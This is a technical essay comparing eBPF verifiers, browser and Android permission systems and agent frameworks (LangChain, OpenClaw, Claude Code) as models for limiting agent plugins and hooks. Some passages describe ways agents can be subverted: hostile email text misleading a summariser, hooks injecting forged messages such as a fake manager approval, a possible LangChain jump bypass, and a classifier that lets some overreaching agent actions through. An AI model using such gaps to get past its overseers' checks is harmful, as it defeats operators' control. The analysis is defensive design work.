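LSM modules have full access to the kernel, and webhooks run outside the API server. eBPF is a middle option that runs small programs inside the kernel under tight limits. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) explains that each program's type determines its inputs, the actions it may take, where it can attach and which helpers it may call. Helpers are kernel functions that do things such as reading the clock or altering a network packet.

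A socket filter, for example, examines data arriving at a network connection. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_SOCKET_FILTER* defines the filter's return value as the number of bytes to keep, so returning zero discards the packet. The filter can read or write only some of the fields describing the packet, and it can call only the helpers on its type's list. The developer declares these permissions by choosing the program type, so they don't have to write a separate list, but they also can't request a helper that the type excludes.

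Before a program loads, a part of the kernel called the verifier analyses it without running it. The verifier must establish that the program will finish, access only memory it may use, and call helpers with valid arguments. In an example from the Linux manual's *bpf(2)*, a program asks a helper to look up an 8-byte key but gives an address only 4 bytes from the end of its working memory. The verifier rejects the program because the helper would read past the end.

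#### A refusal hook that crashed the kernel

eBPF programs can also attach to LSM hooks, where zero normally means "allow" and a negative error code means "deny". For several years the verifier did not properly check that programs returned one of these. Xu (2024), in *Add check for bpf lsm return value*, describes what could happen at the hook that runs when the kernel sets up a newly opened file. If a program returned a positive number, the file system did not recognise it as an error. It treated the number as the memory address of a file, and the kernel crashed.

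Xu's patch records a permitted range of return values for each hook and has the verifier reject any program that could return something else. Xu had considered changing the code that received the return value so that it would treat positive numbers as zero, but other hooks might have had the same flaw. The patch also stops a program written for one hook from handing over to a program written for another, which might follow different rules. Linux adopted the check, and openEuler, a Linux distribution, lists the flaw as CVE-2024-47703.

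The hook was only supposed to permit or refuse, but a malformed answer crashed the system. An agent host can avoid a similar failure by giving each hook a fixed list of allowed answers and rejecting anything else. The lists themselves can be wrong, as some of the ranges were in an earlier version of Xu's patch. A list also can't catch a valid answer that means the wrong thing. According to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*, the meanings are reversed when an LSM program attaches to a specific group of processes, so zero denies the operation.

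#### How far to rely on the verifier

The limits on an eBPF program are only as reliable as the code that enforces them. In *eBPF Security in the Wild*, Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) collected 2,766 vulnerability records from 2016 to 2025. They place 520 in the verifier, 222 in the compiler that turns approved programs into machine code, and 1,851 in the runtime, where approved programs interact with the rest of the kernel. Most records come from repairs to the kernel's source code, so the figures count fixes, not attacks. Even a perfect verifier would not have removed the runtime flaws, which make up about two-thirds of the total.

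One verifier flaw that Chen and colleagues analyse, CVE-2022-23222, came from a list of prohibitions. Some helpers return either a memory address or zero, and a program must check which before doing arithmetic on the result. The verifier listed the kinds of address for which it forbade arithmetic before this check, and allowed it for the rest. Linux 5.8 introduced a new kind that was missing from the list. An attacker could copy the result, add 1 to the copy and then test whether the original was zero. If it was, the verifier concluded that the copy was also zero, although it was really 1. Attackers could use this mismatch to read and write kernel memory at will. If the verifier had instead listed the kinds for which it allowed such arithmetic, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, omitting the new kind would only have blocked some valid programs.

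Checking programs more cleverly adds code that can fail. *SafeBPF* (2024) reports that the verifier more than doubled in size in four years, while formal proofs covered only parts of it. When the verifier can't judge a program, one extension accepts a proof of safety, which a separate checker in the kernel examines. *Keel* (2026) describes 13 previously unknown bugs in that checker, some of which let an attacker forge a proof for an unsafe program. It also presents a formally verified replacement.

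Priya (2025) notes in *BeePL* that the verifier also rejects safe programs. Its error messages can point far from the real cause. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), a language model repaired 22 of 75 rejected programs at the first attempt, and 38 when a tool told it where the problem began. Agent developers would need similarly precise errors from a host that rejected their components, or they might declare every power to make the errors stop.

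The program type and the verifier limit what an eBPF program can do, but Linux distributors and developers don't rely on the verifier alone to contain hostile code. They also restrict who can load a program. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) cites a notice that Ubuntu had turned off eBPF by default for ordinary users on three of its releases. When Linux first allowed eBPF programs on LSM hooks, loading one required administrator privileges, according to Borkmann's record of the change.

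### From structured requests to free text

The eBPF verifier accepts some bugs because it checks the form of data and not its meaning. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine classes of such bugs. In the most serious real case, a monitoring program copied a fixed number of bytes for each file name, however short the name was. The copy included about 4 KB of neighbouring kernel memory, which the program passed to software outside the kernel. The verifier could confirm that the destination had room for those bytes, but it could not determine where the file name ended.

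An agent's host faces this problem far more often. An LSM hook decides whether a program may perform an operation on an object, and the kernel has an exact record of all three. Some of what an agent's components return is just as definite, but some is prose.

| What the component returns | Control-flow power | What the host can check |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Nothing | Observe | Nothing to check, if the host ignores any reply |
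| One of a few answers | Deny, approve, redirect | Whether this hook may give that answer |
| A name | Route, extend | Whether the model or component is on an approved list |
| Edited fields | Rewrite, on tool arguments | Types and limits, such as a maximum refund |
| Free text | Add context; rewrite, on messages and summaries | Length, format and required wording |

The kernel and cluster designs apply well to the powers in the first four rows. A host can reject an "allow" from a hook that may only deny, much as the verifier rejects a program that could return a forbidden number. The host can also let components edit a refund request and then run its validating hooks on the final amount. For these powers, the main obstacle is defining a contract for every hook.

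The last row is different because its output is harder to check. Kubernetes can rewrite first and validate afterwards because an expression can count the copies of a service, but no such expression can establish whether a summary of forty emails still includes every promise the company made. The host could ask another model or a person to compare the summary with the emails, but either might miss something, and hostile text in the emails might mislead the model. Reruns are also harder. A webhook can check whether its container is already present, whereas a summariser that runs on its own summary will probably lose more detail.

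Joshi's remedy of restoring the standing rules after every summary would bring back a lost refund rule, but it would not catch a summariser that added a claim that the manager had already agreed.

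## What browser extensions and phone apps show about declared permissions

Administrators usually load kernel modules and Kubernetes webhooks, but ordinary users decide whether to install browser extensions and phone apps, which come from a much larger and less expert group of developers. Chrome and Android have used declared permissions for more than fifteen years, so researchers have been able to measure whether developers ask for what they need, whether the limits contain damage and whether users read the requests.

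### More power than the job needed

Firefox extensions once ran with all of the user's privileges, as many agent hooks do now. Even an extension that only recoloured a toolbar could read any file and start any program that the user could. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth et al., 2010) examined 25 popular extensions and found that 88% of them needed less than the full set of privileges. The paper focused mainly on bugs written by well-meaning developers, which could let a hostile website take over an extension and everything it could reach.

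They also found that 76% of the extensions used interfaces more powerful than they needed, which made their privileges hard to cut. For example, if an extension can save a setting only through a general file interface, it needs access to files. An agent host has the same problem if its only hook interface grants every power at once. A hook author who only wants to block messages can't request less, so the host needs narrower interfaces before declarations can help much.

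Google adopted the paper's alternative design for Chrome. Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, describe its three parts:

- **Permissions.** Each extension comes with a list of the browser functions and websites it needs. An attacker who takes over the extension cannot add to the list.
- **Privilege separation.** Content scripts read and change web pages but cannot use the browser's special functions. A separate core holds the declared permissions and does not touch pages directly. The two communicate by messages.
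- **Isolated worlds.** A content script and a web page share the same document but keep their program data apart, so the page cannot call or alter the script's functions.

The email company could split its summariser in a similar way. One part would read customers' messages but hold no credentials, and another would hold the connection to the model and never treat a customer's words as instructions.

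### What Chrome's limits contained

Carlini and colleagues then tested how well this worked. They took the 50 most popular extensions in Chrome's directory in June 2011 and 50 chosen at random, read the source code, fed the extensions malicious data and built attacks to confirm each flaw. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions. The popular extensions did no better than the randomly chosen ones. In 27 extensions, a flaw in the core let an attacker do everything the extension was permitted to do.

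How bad that was depended on the manifest.

| What the worst flaw exposed | Extensions (of 27) |
| :- | -: |
| The contents of every website the user visits | 12 |
| Private data such as browsing history, or particular sensitive websites | 8 |
| Websites without sensitive data, or a power that could only annoy | 3 |
| No declared permission | 4 |

Carlini and colleagues reason that without a permission system, all 27 extensions would have exposed the browser's full privileges. Permissions therefore reduced the damage considerably in 15 cases. In the other 12, an attacker could still read the user's email and banking pages, because the extension had legitimately asked for access to all websites. The researchers had expected careless developers to also ask for more permissions, but found no sign of this.

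Isolated worlds worked very well, and only three extensions had vulnerable content scripts. Privilege separation was therefore rarely needed, so to test it, the researchers took 61 extensions whose content scripts were not vulnerable and asked what an attacker could do if they took over a script. In 62% of these extensions, the attacker could not use the core's permissions. In the rest, the developer had built a message channel through which the script could make the core use some or all of its permissions.

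AdBlock was one of the worst cases. Its content script could send the core the name of a function to run, and the core looked up that name in an object that held far more functions than AdBlock's developer had in mind. One was `eval`, another of Miller's magic names, which runs any text as code. Splitting a component in two does little good if the privileged half runs any function the other half names.

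Some attacks bypassed the content script. The Speeddial extension listed recently closed pages by title, and its core got those titles directly from the browser. A website could put a script in its title, and Speeddial would run it with the core's permissions. An email's subject line could reach a privileged part of an agent in a similar way, even if a filter had cleaned the body.

The Google Voice extension turned phone numbers on web pages into links and asked the user to confirm each call, but it drew the confirmation box inside the web page. A malicious page could trigger both the link and the confirmation to place a call from the user's account. An agent's approval prompt is just as weak if the component that needs approval can answer it.

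The most common cause of core flaws was that extensions fetched scripts or data over unencrypted connections, where someone on the same public Wi-Fi could alter them. This was involved in 44 of the 50 core flaws in the sample. Carlini and colleagues calculated that banning both unencrypted scripts and scripts embedded in an extension's pages would have prevented 47 of the 50. Banning embedded scripts would have broken 79 of the 100 extensions, though all of them could be repaired without major changes.

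The researchers wanted the bans to be mandatory because 31 extensions had flaws caused by skipping two simple precautions. Chrome later required extensions that used its newer features to follow a stricter policy. Likewise, the component authors who most need limits probably won't write declarations if agent hosts make them optional.

The study excluded malicious developers. Declared permissions limit what an outsider can gain from an honest developer's mistake, but a malicious developer can declare whatever permissions the attack requires.

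### Why developers ask for too much

An extension or app is over-privileged if it holds permissions it does not need. *Verified Security for Browser Extensions* (Livshits, Guha and Fredrikson, 2010) found many over-privileged extensions, even in browsers that tried to limit them. Phone apps provided a larger sample. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) introduced Stowaway, a tool that lists the system functions an app calls, works out which permissions those calls require and compares them with the permissions declared in the app's manifest.

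Android's documentation gave permission requirements for only 78 functions. The researchers therefore modified the system to log every permission check and ran its functions one after another, which revealed requirements for 1,259. They used these results to examine 940 apps and found that about a third requested permissions they didn't need. They checked 40 of the apps by hand and confirmed that 39 of the 42 permissions Stowaway had flagged in them were unnecessary.

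Among over-privileged apps whose code Stowaway could fully analyse, 56% had only one unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were trying to follow least privilege but making mistakes. Some had followed bad advice from message boards, and others had left in permissions they used only for testing.

Many developers misunderstood which app needed the permission. Of the apps that needlessly asked to use the camera, 81% used the phone's own camera app, which had its own permission. The developer of the email company's summariser could make the same mistake by declaring network access when the host makes the call to the model. Documenting each host function would prevent some of these errors, and a tool like Stowaway could catch others before the component is published.

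Over-privilege can be much more common than it was on Android. An analysis of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs attached to code repositories, found that 99.8% had more privilege than they needed (cited in Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*).

Some developers request unneeded permissions for malicious reasons. DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* describes a fake authenticator extension for Chrome that asked for access to every website. An authenticator only has to produce login codes, and nothing in this extension's code used the access. DomainTools thinks the attacker was probably preparing for a later update that would use it. A check for unused permissions would have flagged the extension while it was still harmless, whether the developer was confused or malicious.

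Update rules can make the problem worse. At the time of the Android study, an app could not update automatically if its new version requested more permissions. Felt and colleagues point out that this gave developers a reason to request permissions before they needed them.

### Updates that stay within old permissions

Similarly, if an update adds permissions that call for a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. Other updates install silently, so the rule doesn't protect users from an extension that starts using its existing permissions for something else.

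Cyberhaven, a company whose software stops employees from leaking data, lost control of its Chrome extension in December 2024. According to Cyberhaven (2024), an employee followed a link in a phishing email to a genuine Google authorization page and approved access for an application called "Privacy Policy Extension". The attacker never had the employee's password, and the account's extra login protection didn't prevent the attack, because the approval gave the application access to Cyberhaven's listing in the Chrome Web Store.

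The attacker copied a clean version of the extension, added malicious code and submitted it. The altered version passed the store's security review and replaced the real one. Its new code downloaded a configuration file that listed the websites to target, which were Facebook's on the machines Cyberhaven analysed. When a logged-in user visited Facebook, the extension collected the user's access token, cookies and advertising account details and sent them to the attacker. Cyberhaven detected the compromise late on 25 December and removed the malicious version within an hour.

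RH-ISAC's *Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions* reports that about 400,000 users received the malicious version through automatic updates, and that this version used permissions typical of software that prevents data leaks. Such software has to watch what people do on websites, so it already has most of the permissions a data thief wants. Island's *Cyberhaven and Extension Takeover Incident* reports changes to the manifest, which declares the extension's permissions, as well as to the code, so the attacker may still have needed a few more permissions.

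The same campaign appears to have compromised other developers too. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher counted at least 29 compromised extensions, with potentially more than 2.5 million users.

A browser cannot easily tell such an update from a legitimate one. The *Security FAQ* for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, treats an extension's access to user data as a security bug only if the extension did not ask for the relevant permission. By that standard, code that reads Facebook pages is not a security bug if the extension already has permission to read all websites, no matter who wrote the code.

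A narrower grant would have helped here. If the extension had been limited to the company's own work applications, it could not have read Facebook. But a leak-prevention tool that ignored personal websites would miss many leaks. Some agent components, such as the approver, have the same problem. A hijacked update could make the approver release a different set of messages under the same declaration, and a host that asks for consent again only when a declaration grows would install the update without asking. Whether to ask again is also a question when an agent plugin's update adds hooks.

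### Manifest V3, and the loss of a control-flow power

Most of these permissions concern data, but Manifest V3, the third version of Chrome's extension format, restricted what extensions could do to the browser's sequence of events. Google introduced it in 2021 and phased out the previous version for most users during 2024 and 2025.

Under Manifest V2, an ad blocker could have Chrome pause each web request and pass the details to the extension's code, which could allow, cancel, redirect or change the request. Under Manifest V3, most extensions give Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them itself. Each rule has a condition and an action, such as blocking every request to a certain advertising domain. Extensions that a company installs on its employees' browsers by policy can still intercept requests the old way.

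Google argued that this would improve privacy, since an extension could submit rules without seeing the user's requests, and speed, since Chrome would no longer have to wait for the extension's code. The new interface also separates powers that used to come together. An extension needs access to a website's data to redirect requests, but not to block them. If one extension's rule blocks a request and another's allows it, the request is blocked, much as in the maximum rule for restrict-only components.

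Developers of content blockers objected. Raymond Hill, who writes uBlock Origin, complained that the planned limit of 30,000 rules was too small for EasyList, a widely used blocking list, and that developers could no longer invent their own ways of filtering. Google later raised the limits. *Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared the old and new versions of four ad blockers and found no statistically significant loss in their ability to block ads or trackers. This is better evidence against the fear that blockers would immediately stop working than against Hill's second complaint, because no experiment can test the filters that developers might have invented.

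The change did less to stop malicious extensions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that extensions could still observe requests. With the right permissions, they can still read pages. The code in the hijacked Cyberhaven extension copied data from Facebook and sent it away without needing to block or redirect anything.

An agent's host could follow Chrome's example where a component's decision fits a simple rule, as the recipient check's does. The money hook is less suitable because it has to recognise a promise of payment in ordinary prose, and a list of patterns would miss many phrasings.

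### Manifests that limit nothing

Extensions for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, also have manifests. These list the commands and menus that an extension adds and the events that start it, and the editor uses the list to decide what to display and when to load the extension. But the extension runs with the editor's own permissions, so it can read files, open network connections and start programs without declaring any of this. Protection comes from judging the author and the code. Microsoft scans its marketplace for malicious extensions and asks users whether they trust a publisher.

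Someone reviewing a plugin could easily mistake a file of this kind for a permission list. If it mentions only a colour theme and two menu items, the reviewer still can't tell from it what else the code may do. Early Chrome had a small, similar gap. Carlini and colleagues left four extensions out of their sample because they contained native programs, which none of Chrome's three mechanisms restricted. Google required a manual review of such extensions before publication.

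Some manifests rely on voluntary compliance by design. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose a file in which a website states what visiting AI agents may do, such as post at most ten times an hour. They model it on robots.txt, which lists the pages search engines should leave alone. They expect many agents to comply because it suits both sides, and leave websites to block the rest by other means.

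Android can enforce an app's manifest because it checks permissions outside the app. Each app contains a library for calling the system, but an app can bypass that library and contact the system directly, so Android runs the checks in a separate system process. The Linux kernel enforces the permission for internet access, so even an app that includes lower-level code cannot get around it. Middleware that runs inside the agent's own program is in the same position as the app's library, and a check placed in that program would be just as easy to bypass.

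### Who reads the requests

Under Android's original system, the user saw an app's permissions once, just before installing it, and could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether this informed anyone. In 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others choose and install apps on their own phones. They told the second group nothing about security beforehand.

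In both studies, about 17% of participants looked at the permissions during an installation. Among those who were observed, another 42% knew about the permissions screen but ignored it that time, and the remaining 42% had never noticed that it listed permissions. Some who ignored the list said they used to read it. One woman had stopped worrying about apps that requested her location because so many did.

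Few people understood the list. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what a permission allowed. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct choice and no wrong one, though about half of the answers included at least one correct choice. The wording also misled people. Permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many respondents thought it allowed charges to their credit card as thought it allowed calls.

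A list of permissions is informative only if everything important requires one. After writing a question about the camera permission, the researchers discovered that any app could view and delete the user's photos without requesting any permission, so even a user who understood the list perfectly could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Android has since moved its more sensitive permission requests to when an app first needs the access, which gives the user some context. *Impact of extension privileges* (2022) explains that a browser extension has to ask once for the webcam and can then use it at any time. For the user's location or clipboard, the extension only has to list the permission in its manifest, and the browser grants it on installation without asking the user separately.

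Coding agents ask for permission much more often than phones do. By default, Claude Code used to request approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for its work, so they don't approve everything.

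Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Overall, 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue made things worse, but most testers missed the danger even when they were fresh. The testers may have been less careful than real developers because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing the prompts.

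People who tire of permission prompts often switch them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either run Claude Code in a mode that skips permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips checks. Parkinson and colleagues describe the dilemma behind this: broad permissions include unneeded authority that an attacker can exploit, while narrow ones produce so many requests that users approve large increases in access to get on with the job.

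Anthropic's replacement is a classifier, a model that judges each risky action and either blocks it or lets it run. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. It has the power to approve actions, but Anthropic restricts what it can read to the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It can't read the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so neither those explanations nor text from a hostile web page can persuade it to make a bad decision. It also ignores any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run unchecked. However, in an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it let 17% through.

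Declarations for components would need far fewer decisions than this, perhaps one at installation and one whenever the powers change. The Android results suggest that most users would not read the declarations even then. But about a fifth of the people in the observed group both knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well, and six of the 25 had learned what an app's permissions were for from reviews or articles. Felt and colleagues suggest that such a minority could protect everyone else by sharing what they notice. In a company, an administrator could protect all the staff by deciding once which components may load.

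A host can also refuse some requests without asking the user. Android reserves its most dangerous permissions for apps that the phone's manufacturer has signed or installed, and ignores requests for them from any other app. An agent host could treat the powers to approve and to extend in the same way, so that no user, however tired, could grant them to a plugin from an unknown developer.

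## What agent frameworks make their components declare

Chrome and Android limit an extension or app to the permissions its developer listed. Agent frameworks now do something similar for a few of a component's powers over a run. LangChain requires a hook to list the places it may jump to. OpenClaw, an agent program that people reach through chat services such as Discord, combines a plugin manifest with switches that the operator sets. Claude Code restricts what a hook may return at each event but has no permission list for hooks.

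A framework can limit a power by making a component's author declare it, or by providing an interface that accepts only certain answers. Neither method restrains code that bypasses the interface, and components in all three frameworks can bypass it. The limits therefore guard mostly against mistakes, and they make components written in good faith easier to review.

### LangChain's list of jumps

LangChain builds each agent as a graph. The nodes are steps, such as calling the model or running tools, and the edges show which steps can follow each one. A hook that runs before or after the model call gets its own node. A fixed edge always leads to the same next step, while a conditional edge chooses among several by reading the agent's state, a shared record that includes the conversation.

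A hook redirects a run by writing a destination into the state's `jump_to` field. Supermodel's *hook_config()*, an annotated copy of a LangChain function, gives three possible destinations: the model, the tools and the end of the run. The hook's author lists the destinations that the hook may use under `can_jump_to`. For example, the email company would list only "end" for a hook that runs before each model call and ends the run if a customer threatens to sue.

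LangChain turns this list into edges when it assembles the agent. It treats a hook with no list attached as having an empty one, as Supermodel's *_get_can_jump_to()* shows. According to Supermodel's *_add_middleware_edge()*, an empty list produces a single fixed edge to whatever normally follows the hook. Any other list produces a conditional edge, which can lead to the normal next step or to any place on the list. The lawsuit hook would get a conditional edge to either the normal next step or the end of the run.

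If the author forgets the list, the hook still writes "end" into the state, but the fixed edge ignores it and the agent goes on to answer the customer. Ignoring undeclared jumps is right for hooks that shouldn't jump, but here it disables a guard, and the code that builds the edge raises no error.

A hook might also list "end" and then ask for "tools". The function that picks the destination does not compare the request with the list. It looks up the node for the requested name, and in Supermodel's *_resolve_jump()* this lookup accepts any of the three names from any hook. By then LangChain has passed the list to LangGraph, the library that runs the graph, as the edge's set of destinations, so only LangGraph could refuse the request.

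Another edge may offer a way around the list. After the model replies, the agent normally checks the reply for tool calls. In Supermodel's `_make_model_to_tools_edge()`, the edge that makes this check first follows any `jump_to` value, and the function never receives any hook's list. Middleware that wraps the model call might be able to exploit this, because the jump list covers only the hooks before and after the model, and LangChain lets a wrapper return an extra state update that takes effect after the model's reply. This is based on reading the code, and only a test could confirm that a `jump_to` value written this way is still set when the edge checks for it.

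#### Why LangChain added the list

LangChain's developers introduced the requirement in September 2025, under a slightly different name. They listed it in the commit message under "Visualization and Routing improvements". Until then, LangChain had drawn conditional edges for every hook, including those that never jumped, and the developers called the resulting diagram "broken". The lists let LangChain draw conditional edges only for the hooks that needed them. The developers wrote that they would have to "really clearly document" the requirement, since a hook without a list would get no conditional edge. They gave no security reason in the message.

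LangChain's list is therefore poor evidence that framework developers consider jumps dangerous, but better evidence on the objection that declarations take too much effort. A one-line declaration gave developers a simpler graph and an accurate picture of it, so they had a reason to write it even if they trusted all their components.

An example in the same commit shows what the list leaves out. A hook checks the model's reply for the word "pineapple" and, if it finds it, sends the agent back to the model with an added message asking for a new reply about apples. The hook declares both of its jumps, but not that it adds a message, or that the message enters the conversation as though a person had typed it. A component in the email agent could use the same method to add "The manager has agreed to the refund" in someone else's name, and its declaration would be identical.

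Two other examples in the commit rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and add a new tool, again without declaring either. When several wrappers update the same ordinary field of the state, the outermost one's update overwrites the others, but messages accumulate. LangChain's declaration covers only one form of redirection and none of the other seven powers.

### OpenClaw's gates

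OpenClaw's native plugins run inside its core program, the Gateway, and register a function for each hook they use. As of late 2026, OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks* describes three conditions that a registration may have to meet.

| Gate | What it controls | Default |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Conversation access | Eleven hooks, including those that receive the model's input and output | Closed for plugins the user installs, open for those bundled with OpenClaw |
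| Prompt modification | Adding to the prompt or replacing part of it | Open |
| Model request | Rewriting or withholding the final request to the model's provider | Closed for every plugin |

A plugin needs all three gates open to rewrite the final request, which is sensible because that request contains everything the provider will receive. An operator opens a gate in OpenClaw's configuration file. If a plugin's manifest requests permission to "read" conversations, the user can also grant conversation access by approving the request.

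The word "read" understates what the user is approving. The eleven hooks behind this gate include one that chooses the model, one that answers the customer without calling the model, one that blocks a run and one that makes the agent try again. Since the prompt gate is open by default, the same approval also lets a plugin replace the system prompt. A plugin that appears to request only the power to observe can thus get six of the eight powers: observe, add context, rewrite, deny, redirect and route. The label is less accurate than the one on Android's phone-call permission, which named the right action even though some users misunderstood it.

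The hooks that rewrite or cancel an outgoing message are not among the eleven and have no gate at all, so a plugin without conversation access could still change what the company tells a customer. OpenClaw warns that the gates are "not a sandbox" and do not cover every hook that can see message data, and it advises people to install only plugins they trust. A plugin that can write to the configuration file could presumably also open the gates for itself, because OpenClaw by default applies changes to that file while it runs.

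#### What the manifest declares

In OpenClaw, a plugin's manifest has a `contracts` block, which OpenClaw reads without running the plugin's code. OpenClaw's *Manifest capability fields* lists more than 20 kinds of entry. Most name services the plugin supplies, such as speech or web search, so that OpenClaw can load only the plugins it needs. Much of the benefit is unrelated to security, as with LangChain's list of jumps.

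Two entries do concern power over the run. One lets a plugin change tool results before the model reads them, and lists the runtimes (the programs that carry out the agent's turns) where the plugin may do this. The other lists the "trusted tool policies" that a plugin may register, which belong to a host-trusted tier of checks applied to tool calls before they run. A user-installed plugin must declare these entries, and the operator must explicitly enable the plugin. OpenClaw rejects any attempt by such a plugin to register a policy that its manifest does not name. Plugins bundled with OpenClaw may register trusted policies without declaring them.

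These entries record that a plugin takes part in a decision but give little detail about what it will do there. The documentation's example policy is called `workflow-budget`, but the name doesn't restrict it to budgets. A plugin that shortens search results must declare that it changes tool results in a given runtime, but the entry has no place to list which tools. The same declaration would cover a plugin that altered the amounts in an order lookup.

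#### A plugin that OpenClaw refuses

Suppose the email company installs a plugin that caps refunds and strips card numbers from the final request to the model.

1. The manifest declares a trusted policy called `refund-limit` and asks to read conversations. OpenClaw reads this without running the plugin.
2. The company approves the request and enables the plugin.
3. OpenClaw loads the plugin into the Gateway and runs its registration function.
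4. The plugin registers `refund-limit`. The name is in the manifest, so OpenClaw accepts it.
5. The plugin registers its redacting function for the final model request. The conversation and prompt gates are open, but nobody has opened the third. OpenClaw ignores the registration and reports a warning that names the missing setting.

The refund cap now works, but the redaction does not, so the agent keeps sending card numbers to the model's provider. OpenClaw correctly withheld a permission that nobody had granted. The company will find out that the redaction is not working only if someone reads the warning or runs the command that lists a plugin's active hooks.

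OpenClaw recognises this problem in its guidance for another hook, which can clean incoming messages before OpenClaw stores them. A privacy plugin has to check for itself that its handler was registered, because a blocked handler "does not protect intake". If a registered handler crashes or takes more than 15 seconds, OpenClaw refuses the message instead of storing the original. Discord supports this hook, but other chat services have to opt in.

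#### Combining what several plugins return

The hook that builds the prompt can also return a list of the tools that the model may use during the turn. OpenClaw's *Prompt and session hooks* explains that such a list can only narrow the host's own. If *T* is the set of tools the host allows and *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the lists that plugins return, the model gets

*T* ∩ *A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

Like the rule of taking the strictest decision, this can never loosen the host's own limit. A plugin that returns no list changes nothing.

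Suppose the email agent can look up orders, issue refunds and send mail. One plugin limits the model to lookups and mail, and another limits it to lookups and refunds. Together they leave it only lookups, so it can't refund the customer or reply to her. Neither plugin's author intended this result, even though both plugins could only restrict what the model can do.

OpenClaw cannot apply these lists when it runs an agent through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because Codex fixes the tools for a whole conversation thread. OpenClaw rejects a restrictive list in that case and tells developers to use another runtime. Rejecting the list is better than ignoring it, the way LangChain ignores an undeclared jump, because the operator learns that the protection is missing.

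Other results combine in less cautious ways:

- **Choice of model.** The first plugin in order of priority to name a model wins, though the operator's own restrictions on models still apply. A plugin that sends confidential mail to a model on the company's own machine must also replace the list of backups. Otherwise, a failure of the local model could send the mail to an outside provider.
- **Starting a run.** One hook can answer only "pass" or "block", and OpenClaw rejects any other kind of decision.
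- **Another attempt.** When the agent is about to give its final answer, a plugin may ask for a revision. OpenClaw's built-in runner allows at most three, so plugins cannot keep a run going forever. But if any plugin answers "finalize", it overrides every request for revision. A plugin can therefore cancel another plugin's objection, which a restrict-only component could never do.

OpenClaw is stricter about the conversation's history. It gives the prompt-building hooks a read-only copy, and a plugin that tries to edit it gets an error. A plugin can send the model guidance in the middle of a run, but OpenClaw labels the text as coming from that plugin, which LangChain's pineapple hook did not do. The text carries none of the user's authority and cannot be used to answer a question that is waiting for the user.

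#### A pass that expires

Some plugins look up information and add it to the prompt. A memory plugin, for example, might search the company's notes about a customer. If the company has barred the agent from searching memory during a particular turn, the plugin could still search with its own access and give the model the results. The plugin would then be a confused deputy, like the compiler described earlier.

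OpenClaw lets plugins request an object called `toolAuthority`, which they can use to check whether a tool is allowed. A plugin that requests it runs in a later phase, after all the ordinary hooks have finished and the set of tools is final. The object is tied to that turn and that set. Before searching memory, the plugin checks whether the memory-search tool is allowed and stops if it isn't. After the search, it checks that the object is still valid and returns the text. OpenClaw then checks validity again and discards text that arrives too late. The plugin may only add context in this phase, so it cannot change the set of tools. If a runtime cannot supply the object, OpenClaw skips the plugin's function.

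The documentation calls the object an "ephemeral capability". It resembles Miller's caretaker in one way, because it stops working when the turn is cancelled or the phase ends, even if the plugin has kept a copy. But a capability in Miller's sense is the means of access, and this object only lets the plugin check whether access is allowed. The check is reliable, but a plugin author can leave it out, since the search in the documentation's example is an ordinary function that the plugin can call directly. To make the object a real capability, the host would have to perform the search through it and give the plugin no other way to reach the notes.

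An older host that does not support this later phase may run the function among the ordinary hooks, before OpenClaw has finalised the tools. OpenClaw therefore requires published plugins to state the earliest host version they support, and older hosts will not install them. The same risk applies to any declaration that requests a restriction, because a host that does not support the declaration may ignore it.

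### Claude Code's contract for each event

In Claude Code, a hook's entry in the settings names the event that triggers it, and the event determines which of the hook's responses have an effect. Anthropic documents 33 events for versions up to 2.1.319. For nine of them, a hook can't affect what happens next. The table below shows some of the others.

| Event | What a hook may return | What it cannot do there |
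| :- | :- | :- |
| The user submits a prompt | A refusal, or extra context | Replace the prompt |
| A tool is about to run | One of four decisions, new arguments, extra context | Override the operator's deny rule |
| A tool has run | A replacement result, extra context | Undo what the tool did |
| The history is about to be shortened | A refusal, or instructions for the summary | Edit the finished summary |
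| Text is about to appear on screen | Different text to display | Change what the model reads |

Choosing an event for a hook resembles choosing an eBPF program type, in that it limits what the hook can return. A reviewer can tell from the settings file that a hook which fires on displayed text cannot approve a tool call. These limits can still allow more than they appear to. For instance, a hook that may only give instructions for a summary could tell the summariser to leave out a rule about refunds.

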